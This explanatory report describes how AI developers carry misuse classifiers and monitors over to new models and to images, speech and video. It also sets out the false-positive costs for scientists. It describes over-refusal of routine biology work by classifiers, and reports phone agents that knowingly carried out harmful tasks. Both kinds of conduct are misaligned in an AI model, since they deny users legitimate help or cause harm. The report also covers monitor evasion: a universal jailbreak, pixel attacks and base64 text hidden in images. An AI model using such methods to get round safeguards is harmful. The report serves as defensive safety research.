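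GPT-5.6 added activation classifiers to Sol and Terra, the two larger models in the family. When the classifiers detect signs that a harmful answer is coming, they pause the output while a separate reasoning model decides whether to block it. Luna, the smallest model, has only the text-based monitor, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI reports that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. Some of the blocked activity is harmless, so users can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. OpenAI also introduced automated checks for suspicious patterns across conversations, which address harm spread over many steps more directly than a stricter filter on individual messages would.

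GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, uses the same monitor design for biology and cybersecurity. The design combines an updated version of the text classifiers used for GPT-5.5 and earlier models with activation classifiers, which OpenAI trains and tunes separately for each model. In offline tests, the reasoning model in the monitor's second stage performed about as well as the one used for GPT-5.5.

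OpenAI made larger changes to Astra's own refusals. It trained the model in simulated agent tasks, many of them modelled on real cyber traffic, to avoid harmful actions as well as harmful answers. It also trained stricter refusals that it can switch on for accounts it considers risky, and the monitors read more of the surrounding context for those accounts. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards may flag legitimate activity.

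Astra has another new monitor, which looks for harmful actions that the user did not request and so isn't a misuse safeguard. Some requests through OpenAI's API arrive without a lasting conversation identifier. The monitor still checks these requests, but it can't link them into one session or pause the conversation automatically. Any monitor that follows whole sessions could have the same problem, so a developer that reuses one in a new product has to make sure the product identifies which requests belong to the same session.

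OpenAI treats the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as High but not Critical, and gave them the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts. If those safeguards include activation classifiers for GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI would still have had to train new ones.

### Anthropic's cyber classifiers

Anthropic also adapted a safeguard design from biological misuse to cyber misuse. WaveSpeedAI's *Claude Mythos Cybersecurity Capabilities* reports that the company introduced activation probes for this purpose with Claude Opus 4.6 and acknowledged that they would hinder some legitimate research. Anthropic's next large step was Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 3*, an online summary of that model's system card, reports that the company used probe classifiers similar to Constitutional Classifiers to monitor three categories of cyber activity, including prohibited uses. Anthropic also limited the model to a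 small group of partners working on defence, and planned to use what it learned from that release in the safeguards for later models.

Anthropic then tried automatic blocking on a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7. It was the first model with the new cyber safeguards, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* reports, and Anthropic wanted to learn from their use before releasing a Mythos-class model widely. In 2025 it had tested its biological classifiers on a model that did not need them, but with paid attackers. This time the users were real customers, whose harmless security work a cyber classifier tends to mistake for an attack. Such a trial is less informative about how the classifiers cope with attacks that use a stronger model, particularly as Anthropic had also experimented with reducing Opus 4.7's cyber abilities during training,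 according to ITPro.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8's safeguards on an agentic task in which the model had to reproduce known flaws in real open-source software from general descriptions. The model succeeded nearly 80% of the time without safeguards and 1% of the time with them, CyberScoop reports. The result comes from a capability benchmark, not from attackers trying to get past the safeguards. Defenders also reproduce known flaws, so the safeguards may block a lot of legitimate work too. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, uses fallback for risky requests, according to Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model*.

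### Independent tests on agents

OpenAI reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.3-Codex in about ten hours, with OpenAI's reasoning monitor switched on. The jailbreak succeeded on 77.8% of a set of prohibited cyber requests, with up to 200 attempts per request. Making 200 attempts from an ordinary account would probably trigger a review, so the figure overstates what an attacker could do unnoticed. It is still a poor result for the monitor, and OpenAI's paid testers had found similar weaknesses.

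Models trained to refuse harmful requests in conversation may refuse less reliably when they act as agents. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) tested nine commercial and open-source agents that operate a phone for the user. The misuse tasks, some of them run on real devices, were based on six laws and regulations and 34 official sources. Most agents rarely refused, and they completed a large share of the tasks. Agents sometimes recognised that a task was harmful and carried it out anyway.

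The researchers linked this gap to weaker activity in the neurons associated with safety during agent tasks. If that is right, a probe trained on chats could also receive a weaker signal when the same model works as an agent, though they did not test this. An external detector, additional instructions and direct changes to the activations each reduced misuse with only a limited loss of usefulness. These results support keeping an external safeguard when a chat model becomes an agent, even if the model refuses reliably in conversation.

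A developer can test whether length alone weakens a safeguard by giving an agent the same task with different amounts of filler. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) does this for harmful and harmless tasks, using four kinds of filler: random tokens, unrelated fiction, related encyclopedia articles and descriptions of other tasks. Because the task stays the same, a change in the refusal rate must come from the added text.

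A developer also needs to know whether a monitor reacts in time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (October 2026) includes harmful tasks split into smaller steps and marks the point in each recorded session where harm begins. A monitor that flags the session only after that point might pass an ordinary accuracy test but would be too late to prevent the harm. The sessions are simulated, AI models supplied the labels, and the paper does not test any company's production safeguards.

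## Image, audio and video inputs and outputs

A text classifier can't process a photograph or a voice recording directly. When a successor model accepts or produces images, sound or video, the developer has to extend the existing misuse safeguards or leave part of the traffic unmonitored. The same is true of the screenshots that computer-use agents read.

A developer can convert the new medium to text and keep the old classifier, or retrain the classifier on examples in the new medium. The developer can also train a small classifier on the protected model's activations, at a layer where a picture or recording produces activations similar to those of a sentence with the same meaning.

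### Converting speech to text

GPT-4o processes text, images and sound in a single neural network, but OpenAI moderates its spoken conversations as text. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the company transcribes the user's speech and the model's spoken answer, runs its existing moderation classifier on both transcripts, and blocks the answer if the classifier finds certain severe kinds of harmful content. The classifier needs no retraining, but the method requires transcription and adds some delay, which is noticeable in a conversation where the model replies after 320 milliseconds on average.

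A transcript leaves out tone, background noise and the sound of the speaker's voice. Some harms depend on these, so OpenAI had to build new safeguards. One is a classifier that checks whether the model is still using an approved voice, and it caught every meaningful deviation in internal tests. Other filters detect music. For biological misuse, a transcript probably keeps most of what matters, because the danger of a spoken protocol is in its words. Names of strains and reagents may be an exception, since speech recognition tends to make more mistakes on rare words.

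GPT-4o's trained refusals also worked on speech. OpenAI converted its written safety tests to audio with a text-to-speech program and graded transcripts of the answers. The share of answers without unsafe content was 0.95 for written prompts and 0.93 for spoken ones, and the share without unnecessary refusals was 0.81 for written prompts and 0.82 for spoken ones. These figures measure the model's refusals, not how well the moderation classifier judges transcripts. Synthetic speech is easier to understand than speech on a real call. OpenAI warns that such tests may miss the effects of intonation, background noise and people talking over each other, and that equations and code are awkward to read aloud.

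For GPT-Live, a pair of voice models that can listen and speak at the same time, OpenAI added tests based on real recordings that users had agreed to share. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) gives the larger model a score of 0.97 for handling requests about illicit behaviour, compared with 0.74 for its predecessor. The smaller model scored 0.94, up from 0.60. OpenAI picked cases that the old models had handled badly, so a new model would probably have scored higher even if it were no safer overall. Gains this large are unlikely to come from that selection alone.

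### Retraining a classifier on images

Converting to text is riskier for images, because a caption contains only what the captioning model mentions. Meta's earlier Llama Guard models could read only text. Instead of captioning images for them, Meta fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that could already process images. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting guard model, which judges requests containing an image and the text answers to them.

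To train a version of Llama Guard that accepts images, Meta reused text examples from Llama Guard 3's training data by pairing them with dummy images. For the rest of the data, people wrote prompts to go with images, Llama models generated harmless and harmful answers, and either people or a much larger Llama model labelled the results. The final dataset had 22,500 examples for classifying requests and 40,034 for classifying answers. Meta also had to extend its rules because a model that accepts images may identify a stranger in a photograph, a risk that did not arise with the text-only versions.

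The guard still loses some information from images. It was trained on one image per request and rescales that image into four tiles of 560 by 560 pixels, so small print in a large photograph could become unreadable.

On Meta's internal test, the guard caught 62.3% of harmful requests with a false-positive rate of 5.2%, and 91.6% of harmful answers with a false-positive rate of 1.6%. Chi and colleagues attribute the gap to ambiguous requests. If a user sends a picture of several objects and asks how to buy "this", the request doesn't make clear which object the user means, but the answer usually does. This helps reuse because a product that accepts images but replies in text can keep its old text classifier for the answers. The guard also had an F1 score of 0.995 on answers about indiscriminate weapons, a category that combines biological, chemical, nuclear and explosive weapons.

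Attackers can also alter an image to fool the classifier. When Chi and colleagues made small changes to the pixels, the share of harmful requests that the classifier missed rose from 21% to 70%. The share of harmful answers it missed rose from 6% to 22%, and to 27% with unlimited changes. Adding optimised text to written requests raised the share missed from 4% to 72%. Both attacks require the classifier's weights, which Meta publishes, so a company that keeps its classifier's weights private is less exposed.

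Newer guard models cover more media with a single set of weights. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter guard for text and images. On image requests, it scored an F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.68 for the best alternative tested. On text requests, it did slightly worse than Qwen3Guard, a text specialist, scoring 0.85 compared with 0.89. In a separate test, it took 2.3 times as long to judge a request with an image as to judge text, compared with 2.7 times for Llama Guard 4.

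*GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) extends the approach to video and audio. Its larger version averaged 86.39% on requests across all four media and 72.85% on answers. Meta found the opposite, so developers shouldn't assume that answers are always easier to judge.

### Reading activations that media share

Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, trained an activation probe for images and another for speech. They first looked for the layer where the model represents the two media most similarly. For images, they compared the activations for each picture with those for its own caption and for the captions of other pictures:

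layer score = average similarity of matching pairs − average similarity of mismatched pairs.

For example, if matching pairs have an average similarity of 0.7 and mismatched pairs 0.3, the layer scores 0.4. The subtraction is needed because activations in some layers may all be similar, whatever they represent. The best layer was the 22nd of 28 in Molmo-7B, a model that accepts images, and the 21st of 32 in LLaMA-Omni 8B, which accepts speech.

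They then trained a small neural network on the average activations at that layer. The image version needed only about 3,500 examples. For the speech version, they reused the English examples from their text classifier and converted them to audio with a text-to-speech program.

These probes, like others, add very little computation. On text prompts, the method was about 120 times as fast as the fastest separate guard model. But the developer has to choose a layer and train the probe again for each successor model. Averaging over all tokens could also cause problems in long conversations, since it made Google's simplest probe miss nearly all the attacks hidden in long prompts.

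Despite the shared activations, Verma and colleagues trained each probe on the medium it was meant to monitor. They did not test a text-trained probe on images, so the experiment doesn't show that an existing text probe would work on images without new data. They did test transfer across languages and ciphers, and a probe trained on half of them was 81.9% accurate on the others.

The table compares results for text with results for other media. Only GPT-4o and the speech probe faced the same requests in both.

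| System | Measure | Text | New medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's own refusals | Answers without unsafe content | 0.95 | 0.93 (speech) |
| Verma and colleagues' probes | Average accuracy on six collections | 92.0% | 93.1% (speech) |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Harmful requests caught | 96% | 79% (images) |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Harmful answers caught | 84% | 94% (image conversations) |
| Nemotron 3.5 | F1 on requests | 0.85 | 0.81 (images) |
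| GuardReasoner-Omni | Average score on answers | 74.98% | 70.58% (image conversations) |

Reading a request aloud made little difference, probably because the words stayed the same. The exception was a set of online comments, where accuracy fell from 93.2% for text to 82.0% for speech. Some of those errors may be false alarms, since the set includes harmless comments. The Llama Guard figures come from separate sets of only 100 conversations each, so part of the difference may be due to the conversations rather than the images.

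### Harmful requests hidden in images

An image can supply the part of a request that makes it harmful, while the text looks innocent. Verma and colleagues compared guards on six collections of harmful requests with images. They trained VLMGuard, an existing method for requests with images, on the same data as their own probe.

| Where the harm is | Collection | Caught by Llama Guard 3 Vision | Caught by VLMGuard | Caught by the new probe |
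|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the text itself | Hades | 76.0% | 98.0% | 100% |
| In the text itself | SafeBench | 68.4% | 73.9% | 91.6% |
| In the text and image together | RTVLM | 56.5% | 94.0% | 89.0% |
| In the text and image together | MM-SafetyBench | 31.9% | 92.2% | 99.8% |
| In the text and image together | VLSBench | 3.9% | 74.5% | 92.2% |
| In words shown inside the image | FigStep | 47.4% | 99.8% | 100% |

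Llama Guard 3 Vision was designed for conversations about images, but it did worst when it had to combine an innocent-looking question with the picture to recognize the harm. On VLSBench, it missed 96% of the harmful requests. An attacker would still have to get past the protected model's own refusals and any check on the answer, so the share of successful attacks would be lower than 96%.

The only result given for the new probe is the share of harmful requests it caught. That share looks excellent, but a classifier that flagged every picture would score 100%. Only about one in seven of the probe's training examples was harmless, so its false-positive rate could be high. A developer would need to measure that rate before using the probe.

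The probe also caught nearly all requests that attackers wrote inside an image and disguised by rotating, mirroring or rewording them. When the text in the image was in base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, the probe caught 0.4% of requests. Verma and colleagues note that a probe may fail when the underlying model doesn't understand its input. If that is why the probe missed the base64 requests, the risk would grow with a successor that can decode such images, as it does with ciphers in text.

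### Image and video generators

A developer can still run a text classifier on requests for images, but an image may be harmful even if the request looked acceptable. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (2026) shows how much a text check alone would miss. OpenAI used prompts designed to produce forbidden images, had an AI grader identify the images that broke its rules, and counted how many of those each of two safeguards would have caught. One safeguard checks the prompt, and the other is a reasoning model that checks the finished image against written policies. In thinking mode, the system reasons and uses tools before it generates an image.

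| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images that broke the rules | 685 of 3,112 | 464 of 6,944 |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |

With only the prompt check, OpenAI would have missed more than half the forbidden images in thinking mode. In this mode, the system turns many harmful requests into safe pictures by itself. The requests that still led to forbidden images were probably subtler, which would explain why the prompt check caught fewer of them. In both modes, under 1% of all attempts ended with an undetected forbidden image.

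OpenAI built the safeguards for ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September 2026, on those for 2.0. It added a check that considers the prompt and uploaded images together, which should help with requests that look harmless in either one alone. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) compares the two generations on the same set of adversarial prompts. The old system let forbidden images through for 1.64% of prompts, and the new one for 1.09% or 1.41%, depending on the model. The differences are not statistically significant, but there is no sign that the inherited safeguards became weaker overall. OpenAI will have to repeat this work often, as its *Deployment safety* page already lists a system card for ChatGPT Images 2.6.

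OpenAI checked some content directly and converted some to text for Sora 2, its 2025 video generator. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes classifiers and a reasoning monitor that examine the prompt, video frames, written scene descriptions and audio transcripts. A developer can reuse text and image classifiers this way, but they may miss a harmful action that unfolds over several seconds if it isn't obvious in any one frame and the scene descriptions don't mention it.

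To test these safeguards, OpenAI ran thousands of adversarial prompts through a version of Sora 2 that complies with harmful requests. The share of unsafe videos blocked ranged from 95.1% for violence and gore to 99.7% for self-harm. The safeguards let through between 94.6% and 99.1% of harmless videos. OpenAI did not break the results down by type of check, so outsiders can't tell how much the reused text classifiers contributed. SecurityBrief Asia reports that OpenAI made its content rules stricter for video than for images because video adds realism, motion and sound.

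### Biology in pictures and speech

Photographs of laboratory work are a hard case for inherited text safeguards. A student and someone planning misuse could send very similar pictures of a failed culture and ask what went wrong, and the image may not show which organism is growing. A caption such as "a dish with pale colonies" would not help a text classifier much. An image classifier could recognise equipment or labels, but it would often need the earlier conversation to judge the purpose. An exchange classifier has a better chance if the model's answer names the organism or the procedure. None of the test results above cover laboratory photographs separately, so they don't show how often any of these safeguards would succeed with them.

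Diagrams can give the same instructions as text. OpenAI asked ChatGPT Images 2.0 for infographics and other pictures that could help a novice make dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert reviewed the pictures and, in a limited number of cases, found them accurate enough that they could help. OpenAI therefore applied the safeguards it uses for models with High biological capability.

OpenAI adapted its existing biological policy to images and extended its reasoning monitor to apply the new version to all of the image generator's inputs and outputs. This seems to have saved work compared with designing a policy and monitor from scratch. OpenAI tested the monitor on 772 images in this risk category. It describes the monitor's precision and recall as comparable to those of its text-based biological safeguards, but gives no figures for either, so outsiders can't check whether the image safeguards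 are equally strong.

For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI also reused biological capability tests written for language models. It had the image generator draw a picture containing its reasoning and a final answer, then graded the answer as usual. The models scored below the High threshold, but OpenAI kept the biological safeguards as a precaution. It again reports performance comparable to the text safeguards without giving the rates, and this time it doesn't say how many images it tested.

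Spoken guidance lets someone ask for help while their hands are busy with a procedure. The questions may be short and spread over an hour, so the monitor has to follow the whole session, as it does with agents. The monitor also has to react quickly, because the user hears the answer while the model is still producing it.

OpenAI judged that GPT-Live's voice models could not plausibly reach High capability in biology by themselves, but they can pass difficult questions to its flagship models, whose biological safeguards then apply. Additional monitors can interrupt and end a call. Passing questions on reuses the text safeguards almost unchanged, although those safeguards may not get the full context if the voice model passes on only part of the conversation.

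The published GPT-Live tests cover up to eight kinds of harm, such as self-harm, hate and illicit behaviour, with no separate result for biology. OpenAI gives no detection rate for the monitors that end calls. At launch, GPT-Live did not support live video or screen sharing, though older ChatGPT voice modes still did, according to *OpenAI News*, a copy of the launch announcement. The GPT-Live results therefore don't apply to a user who shows an experiment to the camera and asks for advice.

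OpenAI discloses even less about biology in generated video. The Sora 2 system card does not mention biological misuse, either in its policies or its test results, so it is unclear whether any of OpenAI's biological classifiers check the videos. A video demonstration could teach a manual technique that is hard to explain in writing, and a transcript would capture little of it.

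## False positives as scientific use grows

A misuse classifier's false positives mostly affect people whose work is close to the subjects it covers. For a biology classifier, these are scientists, doctors and students. If a successor model is better at biology and attracts more of them, the same classifier will interrupt more harmless work.

### Why an average rate misleads

Suppose a service handles 100 million harmless requests a day, 1% of which concern biology. If its classifier wrongly flags 3% of the biology requests, it blocks 30,000 of them a day. If it also flags 0.02% of all other requests, it blocks about 20,000 more. Together, these are only about 0.05% of all traffic, even though the rate for biology requests is 3%.

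| | Biology requests per day | Flagged in biology | Biology requests blocked | Share of all traffic blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 million of 100 million | 3% | 30,000 | 0.050% |
| Biology's share doubles | 2 million of 100 million | 3% | 60,000 | 0.080% |
| Its share doubles and its error rate halves | 2 million of 100 million | 1.5% | 30,000 | 0.050% |
| Other traffic doubles instead | 1 million of about 200 million | 3% | 30,000 | 0.035% |

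In the second row, the number of blocked biology requests doubles although the classifier is as accurate as before. In the third, the developer has halved the error rate in biology, but the average doesn't change. In the last row, programmers add a lot of new traffic, and the average falls by 30% although no fewer biology requests are blocked.

False blocks are spread just as unevenly across individual users. If errors are independent, a biologist who sends this service 40 requests a day gets at least one false block on about 70% of days, while a programmer who sends as many gets one about every 125 days. A developer therefore needs a separate false positive rate for each field, and an estimate of how many users will come from each, to predict how often an inherited classifier will wrongly block a successor model's users.

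### Anthropic's falling rates in 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it announced that it had cut false positives by a factor of ten since it first described the classifiers, and by a factor of two since it released Claude Opus 4 that May. The statement, quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic touts safety, security improvements in Claude Sonnet 4.5*, does not include the underlying rates or the unit, which could be requests, conversations or users.

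In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported the 0.05% flag rate from the month-long trial on Sonnet 4.5 traffic and compared it with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues had published a year earlier. The newer figure is less than a seventh of the older one, but part of the difference may come from a change of unit. The older figure is an increase in refused conversations, while the newer one is a share of queries. A conversation can contain many queries, so the same classifier would normally have a higher rate per conversation than per query.

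Cunningham and colleagues measured the refusal rates of the four systems they compared against the same denominator, production traffic. The rate fell from 0.073% for the oldest design to just under 0.04% for the exchange classifier and the cascade. Anthropic's claims of tenfold and twofold reductions would both fit a fall to that level, since a tenth of 0.38% is 0.038% and half of 0.073% is about 0.037%. This may be a coincidence. If it isn't, the refusal rate rose a little afterwards, when Anthropic moved to the production system, which uses much less compute.

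All of these rates include requests that the classifiers were right to refuse, and none is specific to biology. The rates for biologists could be far higher. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment, the classifiers wrongly flagged about a fifth of the graduate-level biology questions. The activation probe that Anthropic later added to the system also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did, so the average rate could stay the same while scientists receive a larger share of the false positives.

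Some false positives have nothing to do with biology. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* warns that encoded strings, the hexadecimal labels that programmers use to identify versions of their code, and long, complicated instructions can trigger the filters because they resemble attempts to disguise a request. The page advises users to avoid these patterns, and to avoid biology if their application doesn't need it, which isn't an option for biologists.

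### Claude Fable 5 and the retrained classifier

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to an older model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company expected many false positives but accepted them because refining the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology.

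Most of these blocks correctly applied the classifier's constitution, which covered nearly the whole subject, so they were false positives only in the sense that the requests were harmless. A developer reusing a classifier has to rewrite its rules first if they are too broad, but has to improve the classifier itself if it misapplies good rules.

Two outside testing firms measured how broad the rules were. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back to Claude Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

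An anonymous tester tested Fable 5 on 120 multiple-choice questions from a public exam collection, 15 in each of eight subjects, and published the results as *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*. Claude Opus 4.8 answered every question.

| Subject | Questions Fable 5 blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
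| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

The overall rate of 36% is not very informative, because it depends on how many of the eight subjects were close to biology. One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The tester concluded that the classifier blocked school biology more than virology, but with 15 questions in each subject the difference could easily be due to chance. The computer-security result seems to contradict Vals AI's. The tester suggested that the cyber classifier may flag practical work rather than textbook knowledge, which would explain both results if Vals AI asked more practical questions.

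On August 7, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier. Over several weeks, the company had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, with comments from internal and external experts. It then generated new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier. Anthropic reports that the update reduced biology-related fallbacks across its products by about 85% in its tests. Users should see the largest difference when they ask about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork, and doctors and nurses should get more help with clinical questions.

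An 85% reduction leaves 15 fallbacks for every 100 there were before. If people then sent Fable 5 about 6.7 times as many biology requests of the same kinds, the number of fallbacks would return to its original level. Such growth is plausible, since some users had presumably stopped sending these requests.

The update did much less for professional biologists. The classifier still flags virology, toxicology and molecular design, which Anthropic considers dual-use. The company concedes that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. It says beneficial research can be hard to distinguish from harmful research. For example, scientists developing a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

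An overall reduction of 85% could still leave these researchers with no reduction. Suppose 90 of every 100 fallbacks used to come from everyday questions and ten from virologists. If the new classifier flags only five of those everyday questions but still flags all ten from virologists, the total falls to 15, with a 94% drop for everyday users and no change for virologists.

Anthropic published much less about missed harmful requests. It says it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. It doesn't give the share of harmful requests that the classifier caught before and after the update, or the results of any new attempts to jailbreak it. In the same announcement, Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, so they could disguise harmful requests as any of the harmless uses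 that the new constitution allows.

The missing rates make the 85% hard to interpret. A more accurate classifier can flag fewer harmless requests without missing more dangerous ones. A developer can also reduce fallbacks by narrowing the safety margin and accepting somewhat more risk. Anthropic describes the update as a combination of both, but outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

The reductions that Anthropic announced with Claude Fable 5.1 in September are similarly mixed. *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026) reports 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions, which is probably the August improvement again, and roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* calls the second figure a reduction in false positives, but attributes part of it to a change in the rules.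 The new model is allowed to help users find software vulnerabilities, but not to write programs that exploit them, so some requests that the old rules treated as dangerous are now permitted.

### Objections from scientists

Many complaints date from early July, when Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 after withdrawing it because of a US export-control order. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) collected several. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz posted a screenshot in which the model appeared to refuse to list the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research, and asked whether this was how Anthropic supported science. Other users triggered the safeguards by asking about butterflies and mitochondria. Fable 5 displayed a notice that the safeguards were "intentionally broad" and might flag safe, routine work.

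Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that some users' sessions stopped mid-task on harmless requests. The anonymous tester warns that when several agents work together, one blocked request can halt the whole session.

In *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist objects more to the precedent Fable 5 sets than to the model. The biologist argues that if every new model had to carry the same guardrails, people could not ask about their own health or their coursework, and a model might refuse everything from a user with a history of interest in biology. The biologist also accuses Anthropic of making strong public claims about biological risk with poor evidence, and fears that those claims will lead to regulation that delays new therapies. The August update addressed much of the complaint about health and coursework,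 but not the demand for better evidence.

OpenAI has received similar complaints. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a user of its models describes more than a year of refusals of routine biology tasks. The user mainly objects that the refusals are unpredictable, which makes the assistant hard to rely on for experiments, teaching and deadlines. In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a researcher whose vaccine-design question met similar restrictions asks whether a model could infer that a user means well. A model that accepted users' stated intentions would also help attackers who claimed to be vaccine researchers.

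These accounts show that the classifiers blocked legitimate work, but not how often, because people whose requests went through had little reason to post about it. There are some signs of a commercial cost. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

### Weighing one miss against many blocks

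Anthropic's reply is that misuse of Fable 5 in biology could be catastrophic, so it would rather block too much. A simple calculation shows both the force of this argument and its weak point. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the expected harm from answering a harmful request, and F the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is the better choice when

p · H > (1 − p) · F.

If H is 100,000 times F, the developer should block any request with more than about a one in 100,000 chance of being harmful. A developer who believes the ratio is that large will knowingly block requests that are almost certainly harmless, as Anthropic did in June.

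The weak point is that nobody knows H, which is the damage a biological weapon would do multiplied by the chance that this one answer determines whether the attempt succeeds. For most harmful requests that chance is tiny, though it may be much larger for a strong model than for a weak one.

The best direct evidence comes from a randomised trial of novices doing virology-related laboratory work. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. Access to mid-2025 language models did not produce a statistically significant improvement overall. But so many participants in both groups failed to finish the full procedure that the trial could have missed a real effect, and there were signs of improvement on individual steps. The trial also can't establish whether Fable 5, a much stronger model, would help novices.

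F, the loss from a false positive, also varies. A student who gets an explanation of mitochondria from an older model loses almost nothing, while a vaccine team that can't use the best model may lose months. The main argument for giving verified researchers separate access is that a single threshold for everyone doesn't account for this difference.

### Over-refusal across developers

Two studies from 2026 measured refusals by several developers' models on realistic biology tasks. Neither tested Fable 5, which was either not yet available or not included. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) contains 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks with a hidden hazard. In one routine task, the user wants to design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as researchers do when they develop antivenoms. In one hazardous task, the user asks for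 help producing an unnamed protein, and only the attached sequence reveals that it is a toxin.

They ran each task three times with 16 combinations of model and agent software, including models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than tasks with hidden hazards, and the gap grew from the lowest biosafety level to the third of four.

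Most refusals came from the developers' external filters. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself refused another 4%. Combinations that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues think the filters react to alarming words in the request and rarely to the biology in the attached files. If so, tightening such a filter would block many more ordinary researchers for each additional hazard it caught.

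The comparison is somewhat unfair to the filters, because the researchers designed the hazardous tasks to avoid obvious warning signs. They also don't claim that an ideal system would answer every routine task. They conclude that refusals harm legitimate research, but they measured how often systems refused, not how much time or money scientists lost.

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) controlled the wording more tightly by writing each of 47 protein-design tasks in three versions with different target proteins. The benign version might use a human protein, the borderline version one from the tuberculosis bacterium, and the dual-use version a toxin on the US government's list of restricted agents. The 19 models tested refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of the same prompts.

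A high refusal rate doesn't mean that a safeguard is good at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. To measure that ability, they used Youden's J:

J = share of dual-use prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused.

A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. A model that refuses 90% of dual-use prompts and 10% of benign ones scores 0.8. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, although six models refused more prompts overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than the previous Opus versions and was no more reliable at refusing dual-use prompts, so the drop came from refusing more benign ones. A successor model can therefore have more false positives than its predecessor without providing better protection.

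Weidener and colleagues attribute Anthropic's high refusal rates mainly to the system around its models. Nearly all the refusals followed the same few templates. Changing the models' general instructions moved their refusal rates by at most 6.7 percentage points, compared with 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other developers' models in that test. These results are consistent with a separate classifier that makes little use of context. But the study doesn't show whether Anthropic kept the old classifier for Opus 4.7, retrained it or changed its threshold.

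Youden's J also treats every refusal of a dual-use prompt as a success, although these prompts describe legitimate research. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, by Marshall and colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, avoids this problem by dividing its 542 prompts into three sets. Under this scheme, models should refuse 249 prompts for everyone because they concern catastrophic risks, always answer 144 harmless ones, and answer the remaining 149, which are dual-use, only for verified researchers. With separate scores, a developer can see whether an inherited classifier is blocking textbook biology or only work that needs verification.

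Marshall and colleagues cite earlier studies that differ on how closely the two kinds of error are linked. One compared 32 models and found that those that blocked more toxic prompts also tended to reject more harmless ones. Another reduced unnecessary refusals by fine-tuning models with structured reasoning, without making them less safe. The link is probably a common result of crude training rather than an unavoidable trade-off.

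A test on harmless scientific requests also has to be large. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a tool that screens AI agents' plans for editing genomes. The tool refused none of 288 legitimate plans, but even if those plans were a random sample of real research, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 1.03%. When a test produces no false positives, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of requests. To show a rate below 0.1% in virology, a developer therefore needs about 3,000 harmless virology requests with no false positives. The requests must also vary as much as real ones do. The 288 plans followed fixed templates, and the tool's developers found two kinds of phrasing outside the set that made it refuse legitimate work.

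## Fallback models, verified access and account enforcement across releases

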